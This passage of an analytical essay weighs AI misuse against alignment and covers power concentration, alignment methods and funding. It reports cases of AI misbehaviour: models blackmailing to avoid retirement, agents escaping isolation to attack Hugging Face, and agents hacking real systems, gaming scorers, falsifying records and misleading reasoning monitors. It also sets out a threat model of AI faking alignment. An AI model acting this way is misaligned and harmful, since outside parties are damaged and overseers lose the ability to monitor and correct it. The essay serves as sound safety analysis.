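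Barak is less sure that defence has the advantage in biology than in computer security. Open models are improving steadily, so he expects developers won't always be able to keep dangerous biological advice from people who want it. He treats refusals as a way to "buy time" for other defences. Most of those defences would take longer to build than open models take to catch up with closed ones, so there is a strong case for starting early.

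He also argues more generally that in a contest between an attacker and a defender, a much more intelligent player can predict the other's strategy and find moves the other hasn't considered. If intelligence increases with computing power, well-intentioned people could gain the advantage in many such contests by having more computing power than malicious people and using it wisely. This is a reason for optimism about defending against terrorists and criminal gangs, but the attackers have the advantage when the people with the most computing power are misusing it.

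### When the misuser is in charge

Most defences against outsiders give someone the power to refuse permission, which helps little if that person is the one who wants to misuse AI. A chief executive doesn't need to steal the company's own model weights, and a government that controls licences can grant itself one.

Barak describes the danger in government as a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", meaning AI officials who would never leak, complain or resign if a leader told them to pursue political opponents. He argues that current laws don't anticipate AI's ability to identify anonymous people, watch whole populations or make serious decisions about millions of individuals. Legislatures and courts have also been slower than the executive to adapt to AI, so they may be unable to check an executive that acts at the speed AI allows.

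A seizure of power need not look like a coup. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a problem profile for 80,000 Hours, includes a fictional scenario about a company called Apex AI. To stay ahead of China, the American government puts all AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the proposal fails. Apex's systems are subtly biased towards the company in ways that less advanced systems can't detect. A few years later, its executives have enough power to take over openly but no longer need to.

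Hadshar says the story is speculative, but it illustrates why rules against helping with a coup might not be enough. She identifies two dangers besides an outright seizure of power. Extreme wealth could make some people or companies more powerful than existing institutions, and governments would have less reason to serve citizens who no longer provided most of their tax revenue. People could also lose the ability to understand what was happening, for instance by relying on biased AI advisers. She thinks these dangers could reinforce one another.

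The remedies mostly try to ensure that no one person can decide alone. Forethought's proposals, which Hadshar helped to write, include audits for secret loyalties and access to the strongest systems for several independent parties. Her profile adds more:

- Contracts between AI companies and governments could prevent either side from gaining too much influence.
- Countries other than the United States could host data centres, so that more democracies would control the computers that run advanced AI.
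- Companies could have to disclose what their systems can do, how they use them and what instructions they train them to follow.
- Stronger protection for whistleblowers would make it harder for a small group to conspire inside a company.
- Better AI tools for reasoning and coordination could help the public resist manipulation.

Hadshar doesn't claim that all this would be enough. She thinks it is too early to tell how tractable the problem is, because so few people have tried anything. Alignment audits and security inside companies seem quite tractable to her. The economic forces that concentrate power may be too strong to change, and she shares Forethought's worry that powerful people could remove the protections. But almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful today, who could lose everything to a rival.

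She also warns that the work could backfire. Detailed accounts of how a small group might seize power could give someone the idea, and people who believe their rivals are planning a takeover may try to act first. Greater government control over AI companies could make a takeover by executives harder but one by officials easier. Although insider misuse may be severe and neglected, she advises most people, for now, to keep the risk in mind but not work on it directly unless they are well placed to do so.

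### Models that refuse to help seize power

One remedy would be to build safeguards into the model itself, such as Forethought's proposed rules against assisting a coup. Anthropic's written principles for Claude include a section on avoiding harmful concentrations of power.

Barak shares the intention but thinks anyone who relies mainly on a model's character to prevent a seizure of power is "doomed to fail". One reason is that a model able to prevent a power grab would need more autonomy than he wants any AI to have. He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks of American intelligence documents improved civil liberties, but he wouldn't want an AI to decide for itself to leak secrets. He also argues that a model may lack the information to recognise a power grab. An official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, while a model on a classified network has only what its operators give it.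 Finally, he argues that armed forces will press developers for versions that refuse less, because they need systems that follow predictable rules.

His first objection is good against a model that leaks documents or sabotages its operators, but it hardly applies to one that simply declines an order, since refusing to shoot at protesters requires little autonomy. The second is more serious, because a careful plotter could divide the work into tasks that each look harmless. The third is the most serious, because if armed forces can obtain versions with fewer refusals, the protection will be weakest where a coup is most dangerous. Refusals may still be valuable as one layer of defence, since plotters would first have to obtain a version without them.

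Barak would rather use AI to monitor people in power. An investigator can erase an AI monitor's memory after each inspection, so a government could let the monitor read secrets that it wouldn't show to a human. Officials also couldn't hide wrongdoing from the monitor by handing over a huge number of documents. He wants legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have access to strong AI so that oversight can keep up with the executive.

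This proposal still needs an independent institution to choose the monitor's instructions, receive its reports and have the power to act on them. If the people in charge of the monitor work for the leader under investigation, it adds little. AI could make a strong parliament or court much better at finding abuses, but it can't replace one that has already lost its independence. Such bodies should therefore get these tools before a crisis.

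### What laws on AI require

Laws on AI can also address misuse by changing developers' incentives. Guest and colleagues explain why even a company with no bad intentions may have the wrong incentives. They describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would earn its developer $5 billion and bring society $10 billion, while a catastrophe would cost the developer $20 billion and society $1,000 billion. On average, the developer gains from releasing the model if the chance of catastrophe is below 25 per cent, but society gains only if it is below 1 per cent. A safeguard that cuts the chance from 30 per cent to 10 per cent would make society worse off, because the developer would then release a model it would otherwise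 have withheld. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a regulator block such releases.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test how the models behave under attack, assess and reduce risks to society, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't require them to get permission before a release. Developers who publish a model's weights aren't exempt from these duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

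New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents. Those harms include a model helping someone make biological or chemical weapons. The accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, by contrast, is voluntary.

These laws mainly address what customers, thieves or a malfunctioning system might do. They offer some protection against a company's leaders, since published plans and incident reports make secrecy harder, but less against governments. The AI Act bans some practices that would be useful to a repressive state, such as scoring citizens in ways that lead to unfair treatment. But it doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where insider misuse could be most dangerous.

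### Restricting access without concentrating power

Measures against outsiders can make insiders more dangerous. If only a few companies and agencies may use the strongest systems, a terrorist is less likely to get one, but the people who have them gain an advantage over everyone else. Wide access has the opposite effects. Barak calls this a choice between control and distribution, and doubts that either extreme would end well. Guest and colleagues briefly acknowledge that limits on large computing clusters raise the same difficulty.

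Barak worries particularly about concentrated power. He wants narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks, and he wants companies to keep releasing their best models to the public with strong monitoring. If developers trust a model enough to use it for national security or to train its successor, he argues, they should also be able to make it safe enough for public use. This doesn't quite follow, because a public model has to withstand attempts at misuse by anyone, while a military one has fewer users. But he is right that failures inside a secret programme are harder to notice, and the consequences could be worse.

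Monitoring has a similar drawback, because a company that reads everyone's conversations gains power over its users. Barak proposes that only AI monitors should see the data, with clear rules on what they may report and strict limits on how long companies keep the data. This could protect privacy better than human inspection, but users would still depend on whoever wrote the rules. The system would therefore also need independent audits.

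Other compromises try to share access without opening it to everyone. Hadshar suggests making the strongest capabilities widely available when this is safe, and otherwise giving them to several trusted parties, such as Congress and independent auditors. A laboratory could then keep a dangerous biological model from the public without being the only organisation able to use it. Choosing parties that are independent of one another and can all keep the model secure is difficult, because each additional copy is another target for thieves.

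Misuse by outsiders can also lead to misuse by insiders. In one of Barak's scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack that does significant but limited damage. The American government panics and withdraws all new models from general use, leaving the strongest systems only to AI companies and national security agencies. China begins a secret programme of its own, and each side comes to fear a first strike by the other. The scenario is only a rough sketch, but its first steps are plausible because governments often take emergency powers after an attack. Preventing misuse by outsiders may therefore also remove an excuse for insiders to take control.

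The defences that best avoid this conflict don't restrict AI. Screening DNA orders, repairing software and stockpiling protective equipment all make attacks harder without deciding who may use a powerful model. People who fear both terrorists and dictators therefore have a good reason to support these measures before broad limits on access. They would still need separate protection against a government that already controls the strongest systems.

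## How far the partial solutions for alignment reach

The case for putting misuse first also assumes that alignment already has methods that partly work. Developers rely mainly on training models with feedback, using weaker AI systems to help supervise stronger ones, studying what happens inside a model, and monitoring the reasoning it writes before it acts. In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic announced that AI agents had found ways to reduce all ten alignment failures they worked on. A month earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems without being told to.

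### Training on feedback

Reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. RLHF and constitutional AI use it to teach a model to behave well. Developers also use RL to reward a model for finishing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. This makes models more capable but can also teach them to cheat.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, recalls that the models of early 2025 were worrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and most of these models were willing to blackmail people to avoid retirement. Leike wrote an internal memo about his worries, which he says "didn't age well".

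Simple measures were very effective against the kind of misbehaviour that included blackmail. Anthropic's researchers wrote some examples of good behaviour for the model to imitate, added relevant situations to its RL training and generated data for scoring its responses. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, this misbehaviour fell to almost nothing in Anthropic's tests. Leike adds that training a malicious version would be just as easy.

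His broader evidence comes from automated auditing. One AI system puts the model in a tempting situation, such as one where it can avoid imminent shutdown only by harming people, and a second system grades what the model does. On this measure, Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than the Claude models released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved.

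Leike calls the measure very imperfect, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests, and removed it. The finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If its good scores had depended mainly on recognising tests, they should have got worse as that awareness fell.

None of this addresses MIRI's objection that feedback fails once raters can't tell good work from bad. Leike accepts that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. Training also corrects only misbehaviour someone has thought to look for.

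### Supervising a more capable system

Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise systems that are smarter than their supervisors. In one kind of experiment, researchers train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a superhuman system. Researchers then calculate how much of the strong model's advantage survives the poor teaching:

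performance gap recovered = (strong model taught by weak model − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right and the strong one would get 90 per cent if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model instead learns from the weak model's answers and gets 80 per cent, it has recovered two thirds of the gap.

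Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using language models to do this kind of research. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results, and Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers.

This problem suits automation because researchers already know the correct answers and can compute a score. With a superhuman system, nobody would have the answers needed to calculate the gap. Leike's team also spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which require judgement rather than a simple check. He reports little progress on them and isn't sure why.

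Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic oversight methods have worked better than he expected, though people have put less effort into them than he had hoped. But he expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks nobody has really faced the problem of overseeing models whose behavior people can't understand yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he explains that people sometimes need AI help to read a model's transcripts, but only because the transcripts are so long, and that they can still understand what the model is doing. Scalable oversight has therefore succeeded mainly on stand-ins for the task it is meant for.

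### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal activity to find out what information it is using. Hubinger sees an important advantage in this over behavioural tests, because a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test but won't clearly get better at doing so without thinking about the test. A tool that detected the thought might keep working after behavioural tests stopped being informative.

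He wants researchers to test such tools on "model organisms", which are models they deliberately make misaligned so that they know what the tools should find. If interpretability tools can't find a hidden goal that researchers planted, nobody should rely on them to rule out one that arose by accident.

The tools are already useful, but the evidence they provide can be weak. Anthropic used them to estimate how much its models' awareness of being tested affected their scores. In September 2026 it also used them to investigate why several Claude models had attacked real computer systems. In the most serious case, the analysis "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements didn't match its internal state. Investigators can use a finding like that to decide where to look next, but they can't use it to establish that a model is safe to release.

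### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second AI system can read this text for signs of cheating or sabotage. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI searched the reasoning from old training runs and found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common as training went on.

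However, a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences it. Hubinger thinks monitoring may work when a model needs to write something down to complete its task. He argues that in other cases, honest reasoning would be a lucky side effect of training, so he would rather train models to report their intentions truthfully. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, is harder to monitor.

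The reasoning can also mislead the monitor. In one case Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise that a set-up mistake had left connected to the internet. The model uploaded malicious software to a public repository and used credentials from one of the machines that installed it to enter a real company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic ran new reasoning monitors on the transcripts, they caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

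A safeguard against misuse can also stop a misaligned model. The classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop customers from hacking would have blocked this incident and two others, but they were switched off for the exercise, as is normal in such tests.

### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the best recent evidence that alignment research can make rapid progress, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, seeking power, and sycophancy (here, abandoning the truth to agree with a user). For each failure, they gave AI agents a small open model (about 2 to 7 billion parameters) to improve.

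The work on each failure went as follows:

1. Four agents searched the research literature and wrote a shared survey.
2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another AI system checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. If the method passed, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
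5. A separate program scored the result and disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability. The agents shared their findings and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

On each test, a method was scored by how much of the distance from the starting score to perfect behaviour it covered, calculated as (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score). The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these results across three to five tests. The geometric mean penalises uneven progress, which made it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one test. A method that covered 80 per cent of the distance on two tests and 10 per cent on a third would have an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of only 40 per cent.

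For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and they reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the longer simulated conversations tested. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had already reported automated fixes for sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

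Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human researchers up to eight hours each to design a method. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. They produced 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to perfect behaviour and the humans closed 20 per cent.

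Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The humans could not test or revise the designs they submitted, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best, whose score will usually include some luck because the scores are noisy. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general ability, but this may be more because it is hard to get a design right the first time than because the ideas were poor. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better, with more time, resources and incentive.

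The experiment does show that agents can search through many possible fixes cheaply. They cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for the human researchers. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

In most of the study, a strong model was improving much weaker ones, which is the reverse of the hard problem. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. But Chen and colleagues judged Sonnet 5 on the same kind of audit score it was trying to improve, and the two models were close in ability.

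A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. Most were unchanged methods that an agent had resubmitted to try to get a higher score by chance, but in a few cases the agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. They point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

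The study's main limit is that the agents need a test to aim at. They can't work on a failure that nobody has noticed, or one so rare that no test reveals it. The paper's reference to "well-characterized" failures is more accurate than the broader title of the August announcement, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A month before that announcement, OpenAI had discovered a failure that it hadn't anticipated from its own tests. In July 2026 it was measuring how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have and meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents bypassed both restrictions. They turned an internal software service into a message board, and on 11 July they began a large-scale intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face,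 the model-hosting company.

Two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

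METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program scoring their work operated. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but they thought the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer didn't make this check, so the attack couldn't have improved their results.

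In a statement quoted in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Hugging Face had instead inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. METR's explanation is probably better, because METR had the written reasoning from about 1,300 agent runs, while Hugging Face had reconstructed events from logs of the agents' actions. But METR's team had only six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable.

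Under either explanation, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is one of the ten failures in Chen and colleagues' study. The scale and the harm to an outside company were new.

The agents' behaviour also gives some support to MIRI's argument that power and resources are useful for almost any goal. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting credentials for the group. A goal they couldn't reach by permitted means was enough to lead them to do this, without any ambition to rule the world.

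Ignorance can't explain it either, since some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and then joined in. OpenAI thinks its training may have contributed, because that training had rewarded earlier versions of the cheating. It also believes the secret communication grew out of training agents to work together. RL is one of the main tools for aligning models, but here it seems to have strengthened the behaviour that developers wanted to prevent.

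The agents' written reasoning was very useful to investigators afterwards, but it didn't prevent the attack. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't know how significant the messages were. A security alert finally exposed the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The agents had also studied how to falsify their records. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. If agents get better at this, monitors will be reading an unreliable account of what the agents did.

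The conditions were unusual, with impossible tasks, weakened safeguards and an enormous amount of reasoning per task. A chatbot used by an ordinary customer is unlikely to behave like this. But an AI system that does alignment research may also work for days on very hard problems while a program scores its results, so the intrusion is directly relevant to plans for automating that research. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies.

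### Audits that gave no warning

Anthropic's incidents weaken the evidence from audits more. Between January and the summer of 2026, four Claude models gained access to real systems during misconfigured hacking exercises. Anthropic at first described the known cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the targets were simulated, but it later withdrew that explanation.

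In a test, Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

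Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. This weakens Leike's evidence from January, because average audit scores can improve year after year while an untested combination of circumstances still produces dangerous behaviour.

The improvement may still have been real. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Adding more alignment exercises to RL training also reduced the biased reasoning. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took the action only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. Still, the results are what one would expect if alignment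 methods work well on known failures.

Testing can also reveal a problem before a model is released. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's alignment methods had evidently not fixed the problem, but the company found it through testing and delayed the release because of it.

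### What Leike and Hubinger disagree about

Leike is one of the leading optimists about alignment and Hubinger is one of the more worried researchers, but they work at the same company and agree on most of the facts. Hubinger thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned". Both think that supervising superhuman systems is an unsolved problem and want AI systems to help solve it.

Hubinger uses a scale from his colleague Chris Olah to describe how hard alignment might be. Building a steam engine is at the easy end, the Apollo programme is much harder, and solving the mathematical problem P versus NP is harder still. If researchers only need to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, he thinks alignment is like the steam engine and expects them to succeed. But he thinks the Apollo level is still quite possible, because most of the problems expected to make alignment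 hard haven't yet appeared in practice.

The one that worries him most concerns training for long tasks:

1. Companies have strong financial reasons to train AI systems for work such as running a business, which rewards acquiring resources and influence.
2. Enough of this training is likely to produce systems that consistently pursue long-term goals.
3. Most such systems would have a reason to pretend to be aligned, so that nobody would change their goals.
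4. Once a system is pretending, training that rewards good results no longer corrects its goals.

In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophic problem. In late 2025 he still found it the most concerning possibility, and thought it had hardly been tested because companies had done so little training of this kind. Over the same period, evidence led him to lower his estimate of the danger from pretraining alone, in which a model learns to predict text, from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent.

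The third step is the most open to doubt. It may be true of most possible systems with long-term goals, but developers start with models that have learned from human writing and had some alignment training. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, told Transformer that pretraining gives models a fairly natural understanding of human values. But the agents that recognised they were breaking the rules show that understanding those values doesn't guarantee acting on them.

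Leike thinks people can avoid aligning a superintelligence themselves. They only need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and aligned enough for them to trust it with the work. They will be able to read and understand what it does because alignment research is their own field. If humans could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, so could such a system. Even if it lacked good judgement about which ideas to pursue, it could try many and have the most interesting results replicated.

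Hubinger calls automating alignment research "a very good plan" but doesn't want to depend on it, because aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of the hard problems. People may still have to do much of the research when those problems appear, and competition between companies may leave too little time. Leike expects trustworthy automated researchers to arrive before the methods that keep them trustworthy stop working, while Hubinger thinks the methods may stop working first.

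Chen and colleagues' results favour Leike on speed but can't settle the question of trust, because their agents worked on problems where a test could show whether a fix had worked. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research has no such test. Even if no system sabotages the work, automated research could produce a convincing argument that the next model is safe, with a serious mistake that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then deploy the model with false confidence in its safety.

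Replication, Leike's proposed remedy, may not catch such mistakes. A commenter on his essay pointed out that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different errors. Copies of one model are likely to make the same errors, so a hundred of them could confirm a wrong result. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, although those models learn from much of the same text.

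Other optimists rely more on being able to learn from failure. Garriga-Alonso argues that people can fail at alignment many times and still recover, because progress is gradual and no new model gains an overwhelming advantage. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

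Both spoke before that summer's incidents, which are roughly what Garriga-Alonso's argument predicts. Models misbehaved seriously, people found out, and the companies changed their training and security. The argument fails if a model hides its misalignment well enough to influence the training of its successor, or if MIRI is right that the first uncontainable failure will come without useful practice beforehand.

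### Today's systems and later ones

Feedback training and reasoning monitors are partial solutions. They measurably reduce or reveal misbehaviour in current models, but nobody knows whether they will work on much more capable ones. The term overstates the progress of scalable oversight, which nobody has yet used to supervise a superhuman system, and of interpretability as a way to tell whether a model is safe.

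Even for the next few generations of models, less frequent misbehaviour doesn't necessarily mean less risk. As an invented example, suppose a model does something harmful in 8 of every 10,000 tasks and its successor in only 3. If the successor's greater capability makes each incident five times as damaging, the expected harm per 10,000 tasks rises from 8 units to 15. The risk would fall only if each incident were less than about 2.7 times as damaging. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives a similar view of the real trend, that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This is an informed impression rather than a measurement, as the title indicates.

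Present methods help mostly indirectly with systems that people can no longer check. They make it more likely that the models doing the next stage of alignment research will be trustworthy, and they give researchers practice. How much this reduces the eventual risk depends on the order of events, which Leike and Hubinger disagree about.

This changes how a funder should use the earlier worked example, in which partial solutions cut the risk from misalignment from 10 points to 4. Suppose that only 2 of the original 10 points come from systems whose work people can still check, and 8 come from later systems. If existing methods remove half of the earlier risk and a tenth of the later risk, 8.2 points remain. Misuse would then come first only if it were at least 25 per cent likely to have a solution, instead of 12 per cent. A funder who shares Leike's expectations would expect existing methods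 to remove more than a tenth of the later risk, while one who shares Hubinger's fears about training for long tasks might expect them to remove almost none of it.

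## Who pays for and works on each problem

Misuse ranked first in the worked example mainly because of the assumption that it had received a tenth as much work as alignment. Ratings, headcounts and grant totals could replace this invented figure, but none of them clearly separates misuse from alignment.

### Early ratings

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, gave twelve problems in AI safety between one and three marks each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Three marks for neglectedness mean that very few people were working on the problem. These eight have most to do with misuse or alignment:

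| Problem | Aim | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Keep models reliable when someone tries to trick them | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | Notice unusual behaviour, including misuse | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency | Understand what happens inside models | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest AI | Make models state only what they hold to be true | 3 | 3 | 2 |
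| Power aversion | Stop models from gaining more power than they need | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | Make models take ethics into account | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Value clarification | Use AI for research in moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cyberdefence | Use AI to protect computers | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Cyberdefence, the clearest defence against misuse on the list, was the only one of the twelve to get full marks for tractability. But it got only two for importance, so it ties with honest AI, power aversion and moral decision-making on both the sum of the marks (8) and their product (18). The ratings therefore don't favour either misuse or alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the ratings a rough sketch and expected them to change. The two researchers also left out policy work, although they thought it could make weaponised AI less likely.

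In a co-written forum post, Hendrycks explains the marks mostly by how active each field seemed. A handful of people worked on power aversion and nobody on value clarification. Transparency already had a large community and tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US military's research agency, but the field had missed its own goals. Some of these judgements are now out of date. Investigators use interpretability tools, which fall under transparency, to study real incidents, and Chen and colleagues' agents made rapid progress against deception in small models.

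A 2022 request on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability*, shows how little material was available at the time. Its author wanted to know how experts compared the three risks and the value of working on each. The author suspected that incompetence, where a system tries to help but fails, mattered least, because nobody would use an obviously incompetent system. On misuse and misalignment, the author had found one expert survey, which left out misuse in war and didn't explain the answers. The author had also found opinions on how hard alignment is, but none on misuse and nothing that compared the two. The only suggestion in reply was the same survey, which the commenter said had found large disagreement.

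More recent evidence comes from which problems people have chosen to work on and fund. This helps show how neglected each problem is, but it is much less useful for judging tractability, since people can spend a great deal on a problem without making progress.

### How many people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed headcount. In September 2025 it estimated that about 600 people worked full-time, or the equivalent, on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. For the 2025 figures, the author listed 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations and used their websites to estimate how many staff worked on safety.

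A commenter objected that this counts only the staff of AI safety organisations and so misses many academics who work on AI safety. Other errors inflate the count. One research centre is listed with 25 people, but a staff member thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The technical list also has Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

The size of company teams is the largest uncertainty. The technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, or 90 in total. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people who make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries about 300 people, so even this unflattering estimate could be about three times the number on the list. But Olson's concerns include ordinary errors and harm to users' mental health,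 so she may count people who work on neither misuse nor alignment.

The technical total in the 2025 count includes work on misuse, such as research on jailbreaks, as well as misalignment, according to its author. The share working on misuse depends on how the organisations are classified. Those labelled "AI security" have 21 people, about 3 per cent of the technical total. Adding organisations that mainly evaluate models raises the share to about 20 per cent, but evaluators such as AISI test for loss of control as well as for help with weapons. Many people who study jailbreaks are in broader categories, and the count doesn't include specialists in DNA screening or vaccines.

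In 2023, people complained that too few researchers worked on alignment, as others now complain about misuse. They contrasted about 300 safety researchers with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, and noted that OpenAI's team for supervising superhuman systems had about seven members. They argued that the lack of progress was almost no evidence that alignment was insoluble, because so few people had seriously tried to solve it. That argument is now reasonable for insider misuse, but it is weaker for alignment than it was, because the field has grown and still hasn't solved the problem of supervising superhuman systems.

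### How much money

Philanthropic funding has grown even faster than the number of people. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that the whole world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. The largest funder today, Coefficient Giving, was formerly called Open Philanthropy, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. These are the totals in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026):

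| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

In both complete years, AI received between five and six times as much as biosecurity. This is weaker evidence than it seems that misuse is more neglected, because the AI row does not match alignment and the biosecurity row does not match misuse. The AI total includes security, which serves both problems, and grants such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI to track progress in AI. The grants that Coefficient Giving names for alignment and control are $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that does alignment research, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Together they come to about one and a half times the biosecurity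 figure, at least $230 million, and many smaller grants also pay for alignment.

Biosecurity defends against more than misuse. In a call for proposals, Coefficient Giving (2026) mentioned both people who might use AI to make biological weapons and the possible danger from AI systems themselves.

Other funders are harder to classify. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated in November, lists thirteen of them. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, although some money appears twice and several of the 2026 figures are targets. Two of the funders pay for work on misuse explicitly:

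- Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, names preventing AI misuse as one of its main aims in AI safety. It plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, but that also covers other causes, such as animal welfare.
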